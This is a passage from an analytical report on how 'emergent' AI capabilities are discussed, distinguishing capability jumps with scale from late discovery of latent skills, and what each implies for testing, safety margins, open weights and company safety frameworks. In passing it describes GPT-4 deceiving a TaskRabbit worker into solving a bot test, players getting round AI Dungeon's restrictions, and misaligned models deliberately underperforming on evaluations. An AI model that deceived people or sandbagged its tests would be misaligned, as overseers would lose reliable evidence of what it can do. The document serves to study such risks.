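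Anthropic, however, found the ability in its own tests and gave access to roughly fifty vendors of critical infrastructure instead of releasing the model generally. Even if nobody could have predicted the jump before training, Anthropic knew about it before any general release. The version of the argument about scale therefore applies mainly to the decision to train a model, and applies to the decision to release one only if the tests miss an ability that training produced.

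To refute this version, researchers would have to predict specific abilities from smaller models before anyone trained the larger ones, and be right nearly every time. Schaeffer and colleagues' work on metrics is a start, but CSET points out that researchers devised the smoother measures after seeing the jumps. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also notes that partial credit for a wrong answer in mathematics could reward being numerically close or making only one wrong operation, and the two choices could lead to different forecasts.

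Dangerous tasks are harder still to break down. CSET cites a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. It's hard to think of a simple measure on small models that would predict when a larger one would significantly improve those plans. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests looking for levels of prediction error at which whole classes of ability, such as strategic planning, tend to appear. If researchers found reliable thresholds, this version of the argument would be much weaker.

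### Models that people already use

The elicitation version of the argument has better evidence for its first premise. The step-by-step prompt shows that people can miss a large improvement they could get without changing the model, and the password-locked models show that ordinary tests can fail to reveal a skill researchers know is there. Bowman adds that people seem to have discovered GPT-3's ability to learn a practical task from a few examples only after OpenAI had trained it.

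Some late discoveries are weaker evidence because they aren't about capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues mention a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players of AI Dungeon, which ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, got it to discuss any topic they liked. The players showed that the game's restrictions didn't work, not that GPT-3 had a skill nobody knew about.

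There is less public evidence that the abilities people find late are dangerous. Solving word problems and building websites are mostly harmless. Anderljung and colleagues cite a more alarming case, in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But they treat harm from such specialized systems as intended, or at least foreseen, so this is not a clear example of tests missing a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model. The third premise therefore rests mainly on the inference that if tests miss harmless skills, they could miss harmful ones in the same way. This inference is reasonable, especially since harmful and harmless skills can use the same abilities. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help people repair it or attack it.

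It can also take a long time to find out whether a model is dangerous. CSET says that after GPT-4's release, it took almost a year to design and carry out trials of whether the model could help plan biological attacks. The results were reassuring, but people had been using the model all that time without them.

A method that put a reliable upper limit on what a fixed model could do would refute this version of the argument. Without such a method, evidence from long use could still weaken it. Dangerous late discoveries would be much less likely if years of attempts by many users hardly ever got more out of models than developers had estimated, or if the gains nearly always came from tools that did the task themselves. Better forecasts of how abilities grow with model size would not have the same effect.

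### Treating a late discovery as proof of a jump

Using one word for both kinds of surprise makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. Bowman's second claim is that "many important LLM behaviors emerge unpredictably as a byproduct of increasing investment". Bowman explains that a model may consistently fail at a task that another model, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. But the first two examples are GPT-3's abilities to learn from a few examples and to reason in steps, and Bowman reports that people discovered these abilities late.

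Discovery dates are still useful evidence, because developers who didn't notice an ability in a finished model probably hadn't predicted it before training. But a late discovery doesn't show that nobody could have predicted the ability, or that smaller models lacked it. For step-by-step reasoning, the evidence of a jump comes from comparing models of different sizes, and it would be equally strong if OpenAI had found the prompt that elicits it on the first day.

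Suppose three models of increasing size score 20%, 30% and 40% on a test. Somebody then discovers a prompt that raises the scores to 50%, 60% and 70%. This is a big surprise about all three models, but each increase in size still adds 10 points. The discovery gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in a fourth, larger model. If the trend continues, that model will score about 80% with the new prompt.

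Ganguli and colleagues start by distinguishing the two kinds of surprise. They write that performance on a specific task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". They also write that a capability "may be unknown until an input happens to be provided" that draws it out.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" illustrates the point about inputs with a task it describes as one nobody should give a language model, which is predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

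The experiment is a good example of how an untested use can reveal a harmful ability. But Ganguli and colleagues then say it shows how such abilities "can emerge quietly in unexpected ways as generative models scale", and suggest that "such abrupt emergence" probably happens elsewhere, although they had described the racial disparity as rising smoothly with model size. Their summary also gives the jumps with scale as examples of "discovering new capabilities through novel inputs". The jump in three-digit addition doesn't fit that description, because researchers gave the small and large models the same sums.

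Their broader conclusion, that developers can't anticipate everything a model will do after release, doesn't depend on this confusion. But a reader of the summary could easily think that every new use found for a model is further evidence that capabilities jump with scale.

Later papers can also repeat a mixed claim without its details. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), in a section on the effects of scale, cites Bowman alongside Wei and colleagues for the claim that specific capabilities are hard to predict. That claim is true, but readers wouldn't learn from the citation that two of Bowman's examples were late discoveries.

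### Treating smooth progress as proof against surprises

The opposite mistake is to conclude that AI holds no surprises because it progresses smoothly with scale. Part of the public dispute began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called this a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

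"Ever-larger" and the proposed pause in training suggest scale emergence, while "black-box" suggests a lack of knowledge about existing models. The sentence is ambiguous, but it doesn't switch senses, because it doesn't use evidence for one to support the other. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* defined emergent capabilities as "unpredictable properties that arise from interactions within large complex systems". This definition is closer to the oldest sense of the word, in which every skill of a language model is emergent.

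The Future of Life Institute's follow-up page, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), is more confusing. It supports the warning with unexpected or harmful uses of existing systems, including the drug-discovery system and an episode in which GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But it also says the pause would not affect systems already on the market. One could reasonably argue that if today's models are open to misuse, more powerful ones will be worse. That argument depends on increasing power and would work even if every increase were predictable.

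Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quoted the letter's phrase and replied with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergent abilities. According to the article, people don't need to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at nearly any task). Schaeffer said, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

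Even for scale emergence, finding a smooth curve after the fact doesn't show that anyone would have picked the right curve in advance. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li points out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable."

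The finding also has no bearing on elicitation surprise, because even a perfectly smooth trend in demonstrated scores doesn't limit what a better prompt might reveal. In the example of the three invented models, someone who had seen only the two smaller ones score 20% and 30% could have predicted that the third would score 40%. That forecast would have been right for the prompt people were using, but 30 points too low for the one they found later.

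The House Science Committee seems to have taken the metric critique as settled, since according to CSET it described Wei and colleagues' paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". As CSET reports it, the statement is about a paper on scale, so the committee didn't switch between senses of "emergence". It did overstate the result, because Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the reported jumps but didn't show that every ability improves predictably. CSET adds that Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing metrics "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". A reader would confuse the two senses by taking the committee's statement to mean that unexpected dangers in general had been debunked.

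Wei's blog post makes that mistake easier. It lists four reasons why emergent abilities are notable. Two are about scale: people can't easily predict the abilities from smaller models, and further scaling should bring more. Another is that developers train models only to predict the next word and don't specify the abilities. The remaining reason is that, since nobody has tested every task, "we don't know the full range of abilities that have emerged".

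Wei means abilities that appeared with scale but that nobody has tested for, so the list is consistent. But the problem of untested abilities doesn't depend on emergence in Wei's sense, because there would still be far too many tasks to test even if every ability improved smoothly with size. Including this problem in a list about emergence gives readers the impression that disproving the jumps in ability would also disprove the problem.

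### More careful and less careful uses

Anderljung and colleagues avoid most of these problems by describing the danger without relying on the word "emergence". Their "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" is that "dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after deployment". The reasons they list are sudden improvements with scale, the impossibility of testing every task, and techniques that people discover or add after release. They don't use the step-by-step prompt as evidence of jumps with scale, and they answer the metric critique only where they discuss scale.

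Anderljung and colleagues' word "arise" is still a poor fit for a capability that a new prompt reveals in a fixed model, because the model already had that capability when it was deployed. They also list the step-by-step prompt alongside fine-tuning and external tools in a table of techniques for "unlocking new AI capabilities". This grouping doesn't confuse scale with elicitation, but it makes it harder to tell what the original model could do, because fine-tuning or a tool may have added something.

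More recent papers use the word in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "emergent abilities" for jumps with scale and notes that researchers dispute how sudden they are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "emergent" for strategies that designers didn't anticipate, and prevents the confusion by stating that it does so "without assuming an abrupt capability transition".

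*Emergence* (2025), a survey that ranges from physics to sociology, is less careful. It says that ChatGPT's release surprised both the public and researchers, as if the field had gone through a "phase transition", and that Wei and colleagues made this perspective "concrete and rigorous". But their paper came out in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and compares models of different sizes. That comparison can't explain why one product surprised people, many of whom had never used a language model before.

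News about Claude Mythos adds two more meanings. The Cloud Security Alliance says that the model's hacking abilities "emerged as a byproduct" of general improvements, meaning that Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for them. This could have happened suddenly or gradually. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". The AI Security Institute had tested a newer version, which was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If that version had different weights, the result was not a late discovery about the model Anthropic announced in April, even though the two had the same name.

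In these examples, vague wording is more common than a clear switch between senses of "emergence". Both Bowman and Ganguli et al. use one kind of surprise to support claims about the other, and the Stanford article draws too broad a conclusion from the metric critique. The other authors mostly don't say which sense they mean.

### The case for keeping one word

Someone could defend using "emergence" for both cases on practical grounds. Suppose an official has to decide whether a company may release a model. A later model might abruptly gain a dangerous ability, or a user might discover one that this model already has. Either way, current tests don't show how dangerous models could turn out to be. If the official's job is to prepare for unpleasant surprises, it may not matter whether they come from a later model or this one.

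The argument also holds if one kind of evidence is discredited. Suppose the official thinks that over the next year there is a 5% chance of a dangerous jump in a new model and, independently, a 5% chance of a dangerous discovery in an existing one. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. If the official concludes from the metric critique that dangerous jumps with scale never happen, the figure drops only to 5%. Dismissing the general warning because of that critique is therefore a mistake, and the broader reading of "emergence" helps people avoid it.

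The two kinds of surprise can also be connected. When a model is much more capable than earlier ones, evaluators may still be using tests and prompts designed for weaker models, and so be more likely to miss something. The AI Security Institute says it has had to build harder and harder tests of hacking since 2023 to keep pace. A late discovery can also reveal that a capability jumps with scale, as the step-by-step prompt did.

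This defense works for the general warning because only one of the two versions of the argument has to be sound, and the version about late discoveries doesn't depend on the dispute over metrics. But anyone who relies on this defense should present both possibilities as alternatives. They could say that current tests don't show the limits of what future models will do, or of what current models will do with future techniques. This claim is as broad as the one about emergence, and it makes clear what evidence would count against each half.

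Using one word for both risks is much less helpful when the official has to choose what to do. A pause in training larger models would prevent a jump in the next one, but people could keep finding new abilities in the models already released. Further tests on a released model might reveal those abilities but wouldn't show what a model ten times larger could do. The two risks that the official estimated at 5% each could also differ greatly in reality, and someone who combined them as "emergence" couldn't tell which needed more attention.

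By the time an official decides whether to release a model, any jump in its abilities during training has already happened, and testers can look for it. The main remaining risk is that they miss it. An official may learn little about that risk by reading about whether abilities jump with scale.

### Why "it was only our ignorance" is not reassuring

A late discovery can reveal a danger even if it changes only what people know. When doctors find that a medicine on sale damages the liver, the discovery doesn't make the medicine any more harmful, but it does mean that people have been taking it without the information they needed.

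Unlike a harmful medicine, a latent capability does nothing until somebody elicits it. But the person who elicits it may not be trying to make the model safe. Someone who discovers a prompt that helps with a crime has good reason to keep it secret, so the late discoveries that researchers know about may be less dangerous than those they haven't heard about.

If Anthropic's tests had missed Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, the model would have had the same weights and could have attacked the same software. But Anthropic might have released it to everyone instead of to roughly fifty vendors, so a large part of the danger would have come from not knowing what the model could do.

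Release can also be hard to reverse. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a developer may not know how important it is to contain a model until other people have copied or stolen it. When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Running a model also costs far less than training one, so many people who could not build a dangerous model could still misuse a copy.

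An undetected danger in a released model isn't always worse than a sudden gain in capability in a new one. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict the model when somebody reports a problem. An old model's hidden skill may also matter less if newer models are known to have it and people have already prepared for it. The worst case is a model with a serious hidden capability and freely available weights, because the developer can't withdraw it once the capability is discovered, and users need only a prompt to make it dangerous.

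## What each kind of surprise asks of testing and release rules

The two kinds of surprise need different tests at different times. A developer can prepare for a jump in capability with scale before the larger model exists, by making forecasts from smaller models. It can look for latent capabilities only once it has weights to test, and other people will keep looking after the developer stops.

| | A jump with scale | A late discovery about a fixed model |
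|---|---|---|
| When to act | Before and during training | Before release, and for as long as people use the model |
| What to test | Smaller models, and saved copies of the one in training | The finished model, with the best scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning available |
| What to publish | A forecast for the next model, and later how accurate it was | The best score so far, as a lower bound, with the procedure that produced it |
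| When to test again | When the computation used for training has grown by a set factor | When techniques improve or the model gets cheaper to run |

### Smaller steps in training

If an ability appears suddenly as models grow, a developer that makes each model ten times larger than the last may get no warning. Testing a model of intermediate size helps. A model with a third of the parameters, trained on a third of the text, takes about a ninth as much compute to train as the full-size one.

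One trial model may not be enough, because Zhao and colleagues found that models of the same size can differ sharply depending on their random starting points. The company can also test copies saved during the main training run, which take little extra work to make, and stop the run if one does something alarming. The copies must be saved at short intervals, though, because the Pythia models learned to continue repeated sequences between one saved copy and the next.

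Forecasts also depend on elicitation, because a forecast based on a poor prompt can correctly predict how models will perform with that prompt and still underestimate what they can do.

### Searching the finished model

Before release, testers can give the model tools, a large compute budget and fine-tuning on good examples. They can also check their procedure on a model known to have the skill. Since a failed test is weak evidence that a skill is absent, testers should report what they tried along with the result. Readers learn much more from "solved at least 40% of the tasks, with a browser and 1 million tokens per attempt" than from "scored 40%", because they can see what is still untested.

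In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before. METR judged the advance to be roughly on trend, which is some reassurance about a jump with scale. But it also wrote that these tasks could not put an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do. (METR nevertheless thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.)

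Outside testers also have little time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days for the assessment it published in September. It relied mainly on background about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. That was enough time to try known techniques, but not to match the months of experimenting that users will do after release.

Testers should retest old models that people still use. When a new scaffold works well on a new model, running it on the old ones takes far less effort than inventing it did.

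### How large a margin to leave

Suppose a company decides that a model scoring 60% on some test would seriously help criminals. If the company adds safeguards only at 60%, it could release a model that scores 58% with no safeguards, and a slightly better prompt could then raise the model's score past 60%. A safety margin means adding safeguards at a lower score, to allow for techniques that nobody has tried.

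The objection that any margin is arbitrary, because nobody knows what people will invent, has some merit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

But companies can at least estimate a margin from old models, by comparing the best score testers had obtained by the day of release with the best score anyone had obtained a year later. Suppose the gains for ten hypothetical models were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 14 and 25 percentage points. A margin of 14 points would have been enough for nine of the ten, so a company using that margin would add safeguards at 46% instead of 60%. Somebody still has to decide whether nine out of ten is good enough, but any safety rule involves deciding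 how much risk to accept.

The gains should include those from tools that supply part of the skill, since a criminal won't mind where the skill came from.

The estimate could still be badly wrong, because it rests on only ten models, and the one that gained 25 points may be the kind that matters most. Future gains could be smaller than past ones, because developers now build many of the old techniques into their products, or larger, if somebody finds something as useful as step-by-step reasoning. Percentage points also mean different things at different scores, and a model that scores 0% may be just short of success or nowhere near it. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 14, but not to leave out a margin altogether, since that would assume the testers found everything.

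Some companies have measured the margin in time. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a new full assessment when a model's improvement on relevant tests was equivalent to a fourfold increase in training computation, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The policy separated growth in the model from progress in getting more out of it, and measured the second in calendar time because Anthropic had no better measure.

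Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made a similar allowance in a question about capability, which assumed three months of modest improvements in scaffolding or tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Some of the tests had become too easy for the models, and the case relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. Allowing for three months of progress is sensible, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the staff guessed what that progress would bring.

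### Why published weights are the hard case

When someone discovers a capability after release, a company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can keep trying new prompts and scaffolds for years. The international report by Bengio and colleagues, which reviews the evidence but sets no rules, also warns that downloadable models cannot be recalled and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

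Published weights therefore need a larger margin. If a company retests a hosted model every six months, the margin has to cover only six months of new techniques. A published model's margin has to cover the whole period in which somebody might want to misuse it. If new techniques added 5 points every six months, the hosted model would need a margin of 5 points, and a published model that stayed useful to criminals for three years would need 30.

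People who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it. Whether fine-tuning adds skills or draws out existing ones hardly matters when deciding whether to publish the weights, because publishing makes both possible. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the fine-tuned model fell short of its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test, though it covers only the training methods OpenAI knew about at the time.

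Publishing a model's weights makes hidden capabilities easier to find, because outsiders can study the model's activations and run new tests on saved copies, but it also makes those capabilities harder to do anything about. A company could get some of the benefit first by offering the model through its own servers for a year and publishing the weights only if users found nothing alarming. Retesting is still worthwhile after publication because it can warn people who would have to defend themselves, such as companies whose software has flaws the model can find.

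### What the rules require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of legal rules that refer to companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In California, a developer's duties on elicitation therefore depend largely on what it chose to put in its framework.

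The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to use up-to-date elicitation methods and to match the abilities of realistic attackers. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for weak elicitation in their tests and for later improvements, though the code doesn't specify its size. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. The code therefore covers both kinds of surprise, though it doesn't present them as two problems.

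Companies that sign the code must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include models whose capabilities have not changed since the last report. If "capabilities" means latent capabilities, a fixed model's capabilities never change, so its developer could claim the exception even after a new scaffold had made the model far more useful to attackers. The code separately requires an update when there is good reason to think the earlier safety case no longer holds, and a new scaffold could be such a reason. Requiring a retest whenever elicitation has improved would be simpler.

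The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says tests should approximate the most an attacker could get out of the model. Testers should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and should add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. This is a good standard for known techniques, but it includes no margin for techniques that people invent later.

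Anthropic replaced its earlier policy in 2026. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new version as built on flexibility and a "strong argument" for safety, and notes that the company can change it at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the new version drops commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that can revise its margin after seeing a test result has not really committed to one, though some flexibility is useful because nobody in 2020 could have written a rule that named the right scaffolds for 2026.

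Under the new system, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August edition discusses an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes periodic assessments of a whole company as more promising than a single assessment of each model at public release. A regular schedule suits both kinds of surprise because it covers models that a company uses internally before release and gives the company an occasion to retest old ones.

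Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates the two kinds of surprise more clearly than most documents do. It lists several limitations of its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. One is that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe", which concerns models Anthropic has already trained. Another is that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which concerns its next models. The same part of the report spends about one page on models other than Mythos 5 and the unreleased model. Readers will find little there about older models, though this doesn't show how much Anthropic retests them.

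Most frameworks are weak in this area. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether a company's elicitation effort matches that of likely attackers. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, a company has no basis for choosing between a margin that would have covered nine models out of ten and one that would have covered all ten.

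These grades measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could do careful elicitation without promising it, or promise it and do it badly. Stelling and colleagues also hold AI companies to the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. They add that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

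### How academic papers report what models can do

Regulators and doctors also learn about AI from academic papers, which often leave out how the researchers used the model. *Frontier Lag* searched a large index of research for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 that mentioned language models. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It used an AI model to extract details from each title and abstract, and from the full text of about 4,800 papers, then checked the results against a sample that two people had coded.

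One study compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available when its researchers ran their tests. It used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older.

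The figure of 10.45 relies on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text said when the researchers ran their tests, and for most of the rest the auditors assumed 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The researchers behind those papers may have been more careful than average, so the true gap for the others could well be larger. Still, the 10.45 figure is less certain than the sample size suggests.

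This gap comes mostly from the choice of model, not from poor elicitation. Someone who tests an old model in 2026 underestimates AI because better models exist, and no prompt would fix that. The audit's findings about settings are closer to the problem of latent capabilities. Of the full papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. When a paper leaves this out and reports a failure, readers can't tell whether the model failed with reasoning on or off.

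An estimated 52.5% of all the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. In the audit's invented example, researchers test a cheap model with no reasoning, tools or web search, and conclude that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". The result may be correct for those settings but badly mislead a doctor who reads only the abstract.

The auditors did not rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model or better elicitation. They also did not confirm their suspicion that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. They propose a 13-item checklist covering details such as the model's version, the test date and the use of tools. The checklist would let readers treat a score as a lower bound under stated conditions, though it would not improve the elicitation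 itself.

### When safety rests on what a model cannot do

Weak elicitation matters most when a company argues that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Stelling and colleagues call this an "inability argument" and distinguish it from arguments that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively brief and relied only on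 the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it would cause one if able. The overall risk is 0.4%. If the capability tests all shared a blind spot, as Ben suspected of Ana's, the 2% might really be 15%, and the overall risk would be 3%. Strong safeguards would lower the 20%, so this error would matter much less. When the case for safety rests mainly on limited capabilities, there is little else to reduce the risk if the tests missed something.

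Misalignment makes the problem worse, because a model with aims of its own might deliberately do badly on the tests. Low scores are evidence that a model is harmless only if it was trying to do well. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls the claim that Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities the most important in the company's argument. The experiments with password-locked models suggest that evaluators could test such a claim by fine-tuning the model on a few good solutions, but it is still unclear whether this would work on a model that had learned to underperform on its own.

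The argument from inability also gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe, this time from models that automate research, had been low in July. But it said the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Near a threshold, one overlooked prompt could change the conclusion, whereas even a large error in elicitation may not matter for a model far below it.
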